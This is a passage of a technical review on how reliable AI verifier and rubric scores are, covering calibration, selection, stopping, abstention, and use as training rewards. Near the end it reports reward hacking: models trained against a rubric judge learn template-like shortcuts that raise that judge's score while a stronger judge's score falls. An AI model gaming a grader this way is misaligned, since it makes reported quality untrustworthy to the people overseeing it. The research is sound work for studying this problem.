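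The replicate pass rate also cannot be a simple share of correct runs. If it were, it would be above zero for only 81 runs, because only 27 combinations of model and question had any correct run and each had three attempts. It is above zero for 275 runs, so it probably includes partial credit.

Scores also depended on which model had done the work. After Diks and colleagues adjusted for the question and the result, models' average scores ranged from 26.8 points below the expected level to 11.6 points above it. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most correct answers, with 8 out of 72, but its average rubric score was 46.5%. GPT-5.4, run with the same software, had a higher average score, about 63%, with only 4 correct answers.

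One explanation is that the rubrics reward progress. In a manual review of 75 runs, OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision, after doing much of the analysis well. Such a run earns most of the points despite its wrong answer. The judges came from the same two companies, so they may also have favored a familiar style. Diks and colleagues do not rule out such effects.

The four judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their scores. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 98% of a sample of criteria from Sonnet 4.5's rubrics received the same mark in five repeated gradings. However, judges that share a bias will also agree.

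### When people decide what counts as success

Many tasks have no stored answer or test suite. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that click and type on websites, and asked people to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Their verifier runs on GPT-5.2 and reads the agent's actions and screenshots. It returns a rubric score for how well the agent carried out each part of the task and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

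Rubric scores and correctness can differ by design. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can get full marks on the rubric without making the purchase.

Rosset and colleagues compared both results with human labels on 140 runs judged by their own experts and 106 judged by outside annotators. They counted a run as a success if the outside annotators' median rubric score was 0.8 or more. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

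| Result | Labels | κ | Failures approved | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Own experts | 0.59 | 4% | 24% |
| Rubric score | Outside annotators | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| Outcome verdict | Own experts | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
| Outcome verdict | Outside annotators | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The outside annotators' labels are the better test because Rosset and colleagues had refined the verifier over many rounds by checking it against their own experts' labels. The outside annotators agreed with one another about as often as the verifier agreed with them, with a κ of 0.53 to 0.57 on outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 on the rubric. When judged on outcomes, two earlier verifiers approved 22% to 60% of failed runs. Switching them to GPT-5.2 reduced this to between 7% and 28%, but they also rejected more of the successful runs.

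A false positive rate of 8% means that the verifier approved 8% of the failed runs, not that 8% of its approvals were wrong. Few of the 106 runs succeeded, so even a small share of the failures can make up a large part of the approvals. The reported figures are consistent with about 18 approvals by the outcome verdict, of which 11 (61%) were right. Only about half of the approvals by the rubric score were right. On the other 140 runs, where successes were much more common, nearly all approvals were right.

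Even an accurate rubric score can be a poor guide to whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Of 597 runs of a GPT-5 agent, the verifier classified 63.5% as successful by the rubric but only 39.9% by outcome. So by its outcome labels, at least 37% of the runs that succeeded on the rubric failed to achieve the goal.

Human labels also contain errors. When Rosset and colleagues showed the outside annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed real failures at first, or they may have been swayed by a plausible explanation.

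*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatically written rubrics agree with human ones, which is only indirect evidence about correctness. GPT-5 mini scored eight responses per task against a generated rubric and an expert's rubric. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. Because the same model applied both rubrics, any mistakes it made under both would not have lowered the agreement. In a separate test on deliberately difficult pairs of responses, people preferred the higher-scoring response 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the test counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10.

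### How the results compare

The table collects the results on correctness. The success rates for the two GPT-4.1 models are the ranges inferred from the loop's final results.

| Study | What counts as correct | Outputs | Agreement with the label | Correct among high-scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Prints the stored answer | 240 | AUROC 0.796 | 84–96% of 10s |
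| LeVine and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Prints the stored answer | 240 | AUROC 0.764 | 83–94% of 10s |
| LeVine and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B | Prints the stored answer | 580 | AUROC 0.795 | 87% of 10s |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Passes hidden tests | 8,000 | AUROC 0.886 | 40.6% of the best-scoring patches per problem |
| Diks and colleagues | Matches the expected conclusion | 770 | AUROC 0.79 | 34.2% of the top tenth |
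| Rosset and colleagues, rubric score | Outside annotators' rubric scores | 106 | κ 0.43 | About half of approved runs |

The AUROCs are fairly close, between 0.76 and 0.89, but the success rates of high-scoring outputs range from about a third to more than nine in ten. Much of this variation comes from differences in base rates. A score in the top tenth multiplied the odds of success by about eight in Diks and colleagues' study of biology runs, while approval by Rosset and colleagues' rubric multiplied them by less than four on the outside annotators' runs. The approved runs still succeeded more often, because about 20% of all the annotators' runs succeeded, compared with 6% of the biology runs. Programs that RubricRefine scores 10 have the highest success rates partly because its loop produces mostly working programs.

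The evidence that higher scores go with higher rates of correctness is stronger at the top of the scale than in the middle. For both Gemma's scores and those in the biology study, outputs with top scores were clearly more likely to be correct, but correctness did not rise steadily across the middle scores, where the samples are small. The two GPT-4.1 models may do better in the middle, but each result is based on only 240 programs. The verifiers in these comparisons range from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may give different results.

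## What selection, stopping and training each require of the score

Whether a verifier's score is good enough depends on its use. One verifier might always score a working program above a broken one for the same task, but never give more than 6 out of 10. It would pick a working draft out of five whenever there was one, but its scores would never be high enough to end a refinement loop early. Another might give a 10 only to working programs and score everything else at random. Its 10 would be a safe signal to stop, but when none of five drafts got a 10, its choice among them would be no better than chance.

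### Choosing among drafts

Best-of-N selection succeeds on a task when a working draft gets the highest score. That score can be 10 or 4, and the order of the other drafts doesn't matter. LeVine and colleagues state a stricter condition, which requires that in every pair of programs, the one more likely to be correct scores higher, wherever on the scale the scores fall. Meeting this condition would guarantee the best choice from any set of drafts, but a verifier can select well without meeting it for every pair.

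Scores in the middle of the scale still matter, because often no draft reaches a 10. The table shows success rates on M3ToolEval when the model writes one program, picks the best of five drafts, or uses the full RubricRefine loop.

| Method | Four OpenAI models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.64–0.67 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Best of five, no rubric | 0.61–0.65 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
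| Best of five, rubric score | 0.75–0.77 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Refinement loop | 0.85–0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

With Gemma-4-26B, rubric-guided selection reached 0.50, compared with 0.53 without a rubric and 0.85 for the loop. The loop used the same verifier and rubric prompts as rubric-guided selection. The drop of 0.03 is only about twice its standard error, so the rubric may not have made selection worse, but it did not help.

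One of the two reasons LeVine and colleagues give is the disorder in Gemma's middle scores. But the bin figures they cite come from programs the loop produced, not from the independent drafts that selection had to rank.

The other reason is that there were too few correct candidates to choose from. On travel planning, only 2% or 3% of Gemma's single-pass programs work. At a rate of 3%, the chance that at least one of five drafts works is at most 1 − 0.97^5, or 14%. Even a perfect selector that solved every task in the other three families would therefore have reached only about 0.73 overall. The loop reached 0.83 on travel planning because it could rewrite a broken program until it worked. That family accounts for about 70% of the loop's improvement over a single pass.

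A shortage of correct drafts explains most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.85, but not why the rubric failed to improve on 0.53. Both kinds of selection had five drafts per task. On the other three families, 54% to 77% of Gemma's single-pass programs work, so some sets of five probably contained both working and broken drafts. Poor ranking is the more likely explanation for the rubric's lack of improvement on those families.

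LeVine and colleagues suggest that rubric-guided selection works with frontier verifiers but not with the two smaller open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not fit this pattern well, because the rubric improved its selection by only 0.01. Its single-pass success rate hardly varied from trial to trial, which suggests that it solved nearly the same tasks each time. If the five drafts for a task tend to all work or all fail, even an excellent verifier can't improve the results much by choosing among them.

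A score can also help when it guides revision but do harm when it is used to choose among drafts. The rule-based checker that LeVine and colleagues tried helped the OpenAI models somewhat when it guided revision. When it chose among five drafts, success fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, well below a single pass. The checker tests only the form of each call, so the draft it scores highest may be well formed but wrong. Its comments can still help fix a malformed call during revision.

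Selection also requires a score for every candidate. Shum and colleagues used a verifier to choose among 32 attempts at each software problem, and varied how much text it could process. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and the chosen attempts solved 67.4% of the problems, hardly more than the 67.0% for a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and the chosen attempts solved 74.4%.

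### Stopping at the maximum score

LeVine and colleagues argue that RubricRefine's stopping rule needs only top-score reliability, meaning that P(correct | score = 10) is high enough to make stopping safe. Programs that score 4 or 8 go back for revision, so it does not matter if the 4s work more often than the 8s.

That is almost true of their algorithm. Scores below 10 do affect when the loop stops without a 10 and which program then runs. But the loop cannot stop without a 10 before the third round, and about 97% of Gemma's tasks ended in the first two, so lower scores could have decided the outcome for only 3% or 4% of its tasks.

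The verifier can also withhold a 10 from a program that already works, an error that top-score reliability doesn't measure. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no task ended in the first round, although 74% of Sonnet's single-pass programs work. If about the same share of its first drafts in the loop worked, the verifier sent all of those working drafts back for revision. The final success rate was 88%, so at least 84% of them must still have worked after revision.

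This second error does fairly little harm when the score is used for stopping, as long as revision seldom breaks a working program, but it does add computation. With GPT-4.1, the loop took 30 seconds and cost about $0.14 per task, compared with 1.7 seconds and $0.004 for a single pass. Rubric-guided selection took longer and cost more than either, at 77 seconds and $0.27, because it always scores five drafts.

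### Running a program requires a probability

Selection and stopping determine which program is the candidate. Whether to run it depends on how likely it is to work and how bad a failure would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the program works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the cost if it fails. If not running it is worth zero, the expected value of running it is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when

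*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/*B*.

The left side is the odds of success, so the rule is to run the program if those odds exceed the loss from failure divided by the benefit of success.

Of Gemma's top-scored programs, 87% worked, so the odds of success are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. Running them is worthwhile on average if the harm from a failure is less than 6.7 times the benefit of a success. If outcomes on the same task are correlated, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 93%, which would put this limit anywhere from 3.5 to 13.

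Reading a score of 10 as a probability of 1.0 would make the odds infinite, so the rule would allow the run however much harm a failure would do. A user who knows the measured success rate at each score can use that rate instead, even if the score isn't calibrated. A calibrated score is more convenient, because users who face different levels of harm from a failure can each apply their own limit to the same number.

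The alternative to running the program may be worth more than zero. Suppose a success gains $10 and a failure loses $60. At an 87% success rate, running the program is worth 0.87 × $10 − 0.13 × $60 = $0.90 on average. If a person could do the task instead for a net gain of $4, handing it over would be better. Running the program would be the better choice only if its success rate were above about 91%.

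*C* is the average harm caused by the failures that get through. If a verifier catches minor mistakes but misses serious ones, the outputs it scores 10 can have a high success rate while the score is still a poor guide to what to run.

### How many successes support a claim of 99%

If a failed run loses 99 times what a successful one gains, top-scored programs have to work more than 99% of the time to be worth running. Showing that they do takes many test runs, even if none fail.

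Suppose the true success rate is only 99%. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is 0.99^*n*. To claim a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1.

Supporting the claim therefore requires 299 top-scored outputs with no failures. The table lists the number of outputs required for other success rates, and for a plan that allows one failure.

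| Success rate to claim | Outputs needed with no failures | Outputs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Researchers have to choose the plan in advance. If they test 299 outputs, see one failure and then decide to continue to 473, they give a bad verifier two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

A good verifier can easily fail such a test. If its top-scored outputs worked 99.5% of the time, a sample of 299 would contain no failures only 22% of the time. Label errors make passing even harder. Program tests that reject one working program in a hundred would produce about three apparent failures in 299 outputs, even if every program worked.

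The outputs also have to come from different tasks, or at least be nearly independent. If a verifier gave a 10 to one program for each of LeVine and colleagues' 48 M3ToolEval tasks and all 48 worked, the 95% lower limit on the success rate would be 94%. So the benchmark is too small to show a 99% success rate, however good the verifier is.

### Declining to run

A system abstains when it declines to run a program and, for example, passes the task to a person. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of tasks on which the system runs a program, to reduce the failure rate among the programs it runs. The table shows the effect of three cutoffs on the 100-output example from the discussion of calibration.

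| Lowest score to run | Coverage | Failures among programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 36% |

Abstention reduces the failure rate only if the score is informative. If outputs succeeded equally often at every score, a stricter cutoff would lower coverage without changing the failure rate.

Refusing to run programs that score below 10 would also do little for RubricRefine with Gemma, because about 97% of tasks end with a 10. Even if all the lower-scoring programs failed, excluding them would raise the success rate among the programs run only from 85% to about 88%. The remaining failures all score 10, so a cutoff on the score cannot remove them. This is a reason to look for other warning signs, such as a large difference between the first draft and the final program, which LeVine and colleagues suggest but did not test.

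A cutoff that looks best on one sample may do so partly by chance. Distribution-free risk control is a family of methods for choosing a cutoff with a guarantee, without assuming that the score is calibrated or follows any particular distribution.

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, say 20%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, say 5%.
2. List the possible cutoffs from strictest to most lenient before looking at the results.
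3. Run a sample of scored programs for which the outcome can be checked.
4. At the strictest cutoff, calculate how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true failure rate were 20%. If the probability is 5% or less, the cutoff passes.
5. Move to the next cutoff and repeat, stopping at the first one that does not pass.
6. Use the last cutoff that passed. If none did, run nothing.

In the example, 5 of the 50 programs that scored 1.0 failed. If the true failure rate were 20%, the probability of 5 or fewer failures would be 4.8%, so this cutoff just passes. At the next cutoff, 20 of 80 programs failed, which is more than 20%, so the procedure stops. The user may run programs that score 1.0 and claim a failure rate of at most 20%. The observed rate was 10%, but 50 programs are too few to support a claim of 10%.

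Conformal risk control can instead limit the share of all tasks on which the system runs a program that fails, counting an abstention as no loss. It uses the most lenient cutoff for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is within the limit, where *n* is the number of labeled tasks and *k* is the number of failures among the programs run at that cutoff. In the example, a limit of 10% allows the cutoff of 1.0 (6/101, or 5.9%) but not the cutoff of 0.7 (21/101, or 20.8%). The guarantee holds on average over repeated samples of labeled tasks, so an unlucky sample can still produce too lenient a cutoff. The guarantee also allows a high failure rate among the programs run if the system runs very few.

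A "distribution-free" guarantee can still fail if the distribution changes. The first method requires labeled and future programs to be independent draws from the same source. The conformal method requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Both methods also require correct labels. A new generator, a new verifier prompt or outdated documentation can invalidate either guarantee.

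Both guarantees hold only on average across the mix of tasks, so a cutoff that keeps failures below 20% overall may still allow 30% on trade calculations.

### Using the score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. A verifier's score can serve as the reward for each attempt. Training uses the scores of all the attempts, whereas selection uses only the highest score for each task.

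Shum and colleagues found that this difference matters. They compared two verifiers that were almost equally good at selecting software fixes and used each to train an agent.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Effect on the agent | Smooth improvement | Instability, then collapse |

The AUROCs differ by 0.095, and the ECEs differ by a factor of 2.7. Shum and colleagues conclude that success at selection is not enough to show that a verifier will work as a reward.

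In an invented example, two of four attempts at a problem are correct. One verifier gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. Another gives the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt yields a correct one with either verifier. But if training compares each score with the group's average, the second verifier's scores strongly discourage the correct attempt that got 0.1 and slightly encourage the wrong one that got 0.6.

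In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B with four rewards. Their final verifier, also called SWE-RM, supplied the score for two of those rewards.

- The execution-based reward depended on whether the fix passed the tests.
- The execution-free reward was SWE-RM's score.
- The hybrid reward was the score plus 1 if the attempt solved the issue, the score minus 0.5 if the agent did not finish, and the score alone otherwise.
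- The last reward was the score of a poorly calibrated verifier that was about as good at selection.

The agent trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with the execution-based reward. This difference of 15 problems out of 500 could be partly due to chance. Training on SWE-RM's score alone led to faster early progress than training on the tests alone, but weaker results later. The next table gives the percentages on four other benchmarks.

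| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid reward came first on all four benchmarks, which makes its advantage on SWE-bench Verified more credible. SWE-RM's score and the tests performed about equally well when each was used alone. With the poorly calibrated verifier, the agent scored only 48% to 64% as high as it did with SWE-RM's score.

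The hybrid reward reduces the harm from verifier errors. SWE-RM's score lies between 0 and 1, so an attempt that passes the tests receives at least 1, and one that fails receives at most 1. The verifier therefore can't rank a failed attempt above a successful one, and only orders attempts with the same test result. This is useful when every attempt at a problem fails, because the tests alone then give the agent no basis for preferring one attempt to another.

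These experiments do not isolate the effect of calibration. The poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUROC. It was trained on 5,000 attempts at problems from one collection, all by a different model from the agents under study, while SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 attempts by several models on several collections. The two verifiers in the first comparison were each trained on 20,000 attempts, but their training data differed in sources and in the ratio of successes to failures. Any of these differences could have caused the poor results.

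More training data also tends to improve calibration and discrimination together. In a separate test, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 100,000 attempts lowered ECE from 0.232 to 0.067 and made the scores of successful and unsuccessful attempts easier to tell apart. A verifier with bad calibration is therefore likely to have other faults.

### Calibration and the policy gradient

Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that calibration matters for training. Their argument concerns the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the agent's parameters.

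For each attempt, let *c* be 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, let *r* be its score, and let *g* be the change in parameters that would make the attempt more likely. Ideally, training would follow the average of *cg*, but with the score as the reward, it follows the average of *rg*. Shum and colleagues state that the two averages are equal if the score is calibrated. The score would then add no bias to the expected gradient.

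A constant score is a counterexample. Suppose an agent uses two methods, each half the time. The first always works and the second never does. The agent has one parameter, with *g* = 0.5 for the first method and *g* = −0.5 for the second.

| Score | ECE | Average of *rg* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first method, 0 for the second | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for both | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the first, 0 for the second | 0.25 | 0.125 |

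The ideal gradient is 0.25, which makes the first method more likely. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half the attempts are correct, but it gives an expected gradient of zero. Any constant reward does the same, because the average of *g* is always zero, since making some attempts more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.

The gap in the proof is that calibration says nothing about how *c* and *g* are related among attempts with the same score. The bias of the gradient is the average of (*r* − *c*)*g*. Writing *a*(*r*) for the share of attempts with score *r* that are correct, this splits into two parts:

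average of (*r* − *a*(*r*))*g* + average of (*a*(*r*) − *c*)*g*.

Calibration makes the first part zero, and Shum and colleagues' formula for the bias includes only that part. The second part is zero if, among attempts with the same score, correctness is independent of *g*. This condition is demanding because it means that, once the score is known, the agent's choice of actions gives no further information about whether it succeeded. With the constant score, the second part is −0.25, which cancels the whole gradient.

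Calibration is not necessary for the right gradient direction either. The last verifier in the table has the worst ECE, but its gradient points in the same direction as the ideal one and is half as long, so a larger training step would make up the difference.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a more general case. It assumes that a verifier approves or rejects each output, and that its error rates depend only on whether the output is correct. If it approves 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7*c*, where *c* is 0 for a wrong output and 1 for a right one. The constant 0.2 doesn't affect the expected gradient, which is therefore 70% as large as the one a perfect verifier would give and points in the same direction.

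The paper calls the uncorrected gradient biased and looks for estimates that are equal or parallel to the true gradient. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise estimates the noise in the reward and corrects for it before each update. Under the assumption about error rates, however, the uncorrected gradient is already parallel to the true one in expectation. The more serious danger is a verifier whose errors depend on something the agent can change, such as its code style, because training may then teach the agent that style instead of correctness.

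Shum and colleagues also claim that miscalibration always increases the variance of the gradient, or at least never lowers it. Halving a calibrated score disproves this. With the perfect score in the example, *rg* is 0.5 for the first method and 0 for the second, so the variance is 0.0625. Halving the score raises ECE from 0 to 0.25, but the values of *rg* become 0.25 and 0, and the variance falls to 0.0156, a quarter of what it was.

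The error comes from a covariance term in the paper's formula for the variance. The stated inequality omits this term, which can be negative and large enough to outweigh the variance that miscalibration adds. The lower variance is no real advantage, because the gradient has also shrunk by half and is exactly as noisy relative to its size as before.

### What group normalization cancels

The training method in these experiments removes some calibration errors automatically. For each problem, Shum and colleagues have the agent make 16 attempts. They subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation:

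advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

Training uses this advantage in place of the raw reward. If every score in a group rises by 0.2, the mean also rises by 0.2, so each score's difference from the mean stays the same. If every score halves, those differences and the standard deviation both halve, so their ratio stays the same. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 give advantages of 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, and so do scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10. If the score is the only reward, a verifier could score far too high on one problem and far too low on another without affecting training, as long as each error shifts or rescales all the scores for that problem together.

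With the hybrid reward, the scale of the score matters. A shift in the score still cancels, because the score is part of the reward in all three cases. But halving the score reduces its weight relative to the fixed amounts for passing the tests or failing to finish, which changes how much the agent learns from the verifier and how much from the tests.

Normalization does not fix every error. If a verifier gives 0.99 to both good and very good attempts, no shift or rescaling can restore the distinction, and attempts ranked in the wrong order stay in that order. Normalization can also magnify noise. If all 16 attempts fail and score between 0.10 and 0.12, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives these differences as much weight as those in a group with clear successes and failures. Scores that low are close to calibrated for failed attempts, but the agent would still learn from differences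 that may mean nothing. Shum and colleagues leave out problems that are too easy or too hard, which should make such groups less common.

The paper's argument about discrimination needs a similar adjustment. It reasons that an AUROC of 0.669 means 33% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt push training the wrong way. But this AUROC mostly compares attempts at different problems, while normalization compares only attempts at the same problem. Within-task discrimination would better predict how a verifier will perform as a reward.

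A cleaner experiment could separate the effects of calibration and discrimination. Researchers could take one verifier, distort its scores without changing their order or creating ties, and train one agent on the original scores and another on the distorted ones. AUROC and selection would be identical, so any difference between the agents beyond chance would come from the size and spacing of the scores. If the distortion were only a shift or a rescaling and the score were the only reward, the two agents should do equally well, because group normalization would cancel the distortion.

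## How reliability changes with the generator, selection and optimisation

A verifier's calibration, including how often its top-scored outputs work, depends on the source of the outputs it scores. Even with the same verifier model and prompt, a score of 10 can be reliable for one generator's programs and nearly uninformative for another's. A 10 can also become less reliable when a system keeps generating drafts until one passes, or trains a generator to earn high scores.

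### A change in the base rate

In the 100-output example, the top score had a likelihood ratio of 5.06, so a correct output was about five times as likely as an incorrect one to get it. Suppose the ratio stays the same when the verifier scores outputs from generators with different success rates.

| Base rate | Odds before scoring | Odds after a top score | Correct among top-scored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
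| 64% | 1.78 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.10 | 9% |

If correct and incorrect outputs each keep the same distribution of scores, the AUROC is 0.82 in every row. But a top score recalibrated to 0.90 on the first generator would be 34 percentage points too high for the second and 81 too high for the third.

When only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple:

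new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

For the 20% generator, this gives odds of 9 × 0.25/1.78 = 1.27, or a probability of 56%. The correction needs only the new generator's success rate, which takes fewer labeled outputs to estimate than a full reliability table. It fails if the new generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

Base rates vary widely between generators. On M3ToolEval's travel-planning tasks, single-pass programs work about 3% of the time when Gemma-4-26B writes them and 73% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 does. If a top score had a likelihood ratio of 5.06 for both models, a program with that score would have a 14% chance of working if it came from Gemma and a 93% chance if it came from Sonnet.

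### Gemma's verifier on unrevised drafts

LeVine and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and changed the outputs it scored. They had Gemma score 2,160 drafts that had never been through the refinement loop, using the same rubric and scoring prompts as before. That total equals five drafts for each of 48 tasks in nine trials, although one caption gives ten trials.

| | Programs from the loop | Unrevised drafts |
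|---|---|---|
| Scored programs | 580 | 2,160 |
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| ECE | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| Correct among 10s | 87% | 77% |

A lower base rate could explain much of the fall in the last row. About half of Gemma's single-pass programs work. The share for the 580 programs from the loop is not reported, but if 31% of those below the top score worked, as supposed earlier, then 63% of all 580 did. A score of 10 would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4. With the same ratio and a base rate of 50%, 80% of the 10s would be correct, which would account for seven of the ten percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the reported AUROC is compatible with between 57% and 76% of the 580 programs working. Across that range, the predicted reliability goes from 84% to 68%, so the base rate might explain only a third of the fall or all of it.

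A lower base rate can't by itself lower the AUROC. Both samples come from the same 48 tasks, so the evidence for a real drop in AUROC is weaker than you would expect from the number of programs. There are still good reasons to expect a drop. In the loop, the verifier gives low scores mostly to first drafts and 10s mostly to their revisions, so many of the programs are easy to tell apart. The loop also contributes more programs for tasks that need more rounds, while the other sample has five drafts for every task.

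The results by task family show how uneven the top score was.

| Task family | Single-pass programs that work | Correct among unrevised 10s |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 75% | 100% |
| Trade calculations | 77% | 82% |
| Travel planning | 3% | 0 of 13 selected programs |

On DNA sequences, a score of 10 was strong evidence that a program worked, but on trade calculations it was very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A correction that used one ratio for the whole benchmark would be wrong for both.

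If working drafts are rare enough, a verifier can reject almost every broken draft and still be wrong nearly every time it approves one. The travel result is close to what the base rate predicts. The verifier gave no 10s in 122 of the 135 sets of five drafts, and nearly all of those drafts were broken. In the other 13 sets, the selected program had a 10 and failed. With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, only 11% of top-scored programs would work, so there would be a 22% chance of 13 independent selections all failing.

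### Sampling until something passes

Retrying after a rejection can make a system's approvals less reliable. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the generator solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 10% of the time. For each task, the system generates outputs until one passes or it reaches a limit on attempts.

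On an easy task, a single sample is right and passes the verifier 72% of the time, and is wrong but still passes 1% of the time. On a hard task, the figures are 8% and 9%. Averaged over both kinds of task, 40% of samples are right and pass and 5% are wrong and pass, so 89% of the passed outputs are right. Drawing more samples per task changes these figures.

| Samples allowed | Right output passed | Wrong output passed | Nothing passed | Right among passed |
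|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 89% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 8.9% | 38.1% | 86% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 16.7% | 19.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 69.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 75% |
| No limit | 72.8% | 27.2% | 0% | 73% |

The verifier's error rates are the same for every sample, but the mix of tasks still without a passing output changes after each attempt. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where fewer than half of the passed outputs are right. Of the outputs that pass on the first attempt, 89% are right, compared with 77% on the second and 63% on the third. A user who knows how many attempts came before an approval should trust a later approval less.

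Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how the loss from a wrong output compares with the gain from a right one. In this example, the best limit is four samples if the two are equal, and one if the loss is four times the gain.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their verifiers were the short test suites of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks. They used much longer test suites for the same tasks to check which passing programs were correct.

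Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the short tests, mostly on a subset of tasks with poor tests. This limits the accuracy a model can reach by sampling more programs, to 73% in the example above. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's programs that pass the tests, the weak model cannot match it, however many programs it writes.

Stroebl and colleagues also drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task. They trace the decline to the mix of easy and hard tasks, as in the example, but could not explain why wrong approvals rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B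 and only gradually for the Code Llama models.

Their tests never rejected a correct program, but rubric verifiers often reject correct outputs. This makes repeated sampling less reliable, because the system then samples again and may accept a wrong output. If the verifier in the example passed only 50% of correct outputs instead of 80%, the ceiling would fall from 73% to 67%.

More recently, LeVine and colleagues chose the best of up to five drafts by rubric score. On the four OpenAI models, the success rate was still rising at five drafts. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a success rate does not penalise failures. In the example, too, the share of tasks solved keeps rising while approvals become less reliable. Weighting the rubric score by token probabilities, as Kwok and colleagues do, improved selection only slightly, by at most 0.03 on the three models that provide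 those probabilities.

### Training a generator against a rubric

Training changes the generator, unlike sampling and selection, so a scoring mistake can affect which outputs the verifier sees next. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, say that errors in applying a rubric add noise when the responses are fixed, but become an incentive during training. Best-of-N selection can do more than add noise, because it can favor the same error on task after task, but it cannot make that error more common among the drafts.

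The classic result predates rubric rewards and concerns learned reward models, which are trained to score responses. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained against such a model and saw quality on a separate "gold" measure rise and then fall.

Yang and colleagues found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score Sonnet gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

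The medical gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points. A fixed correction for the more generous judge, fitted at the 29-point gap, would therefore have later been off by 15 points. Sonnet is not ground truth either, and its own errors could have changed as the answers changed. However, the trained model's outputs had also become more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with it having learned shortcuts.

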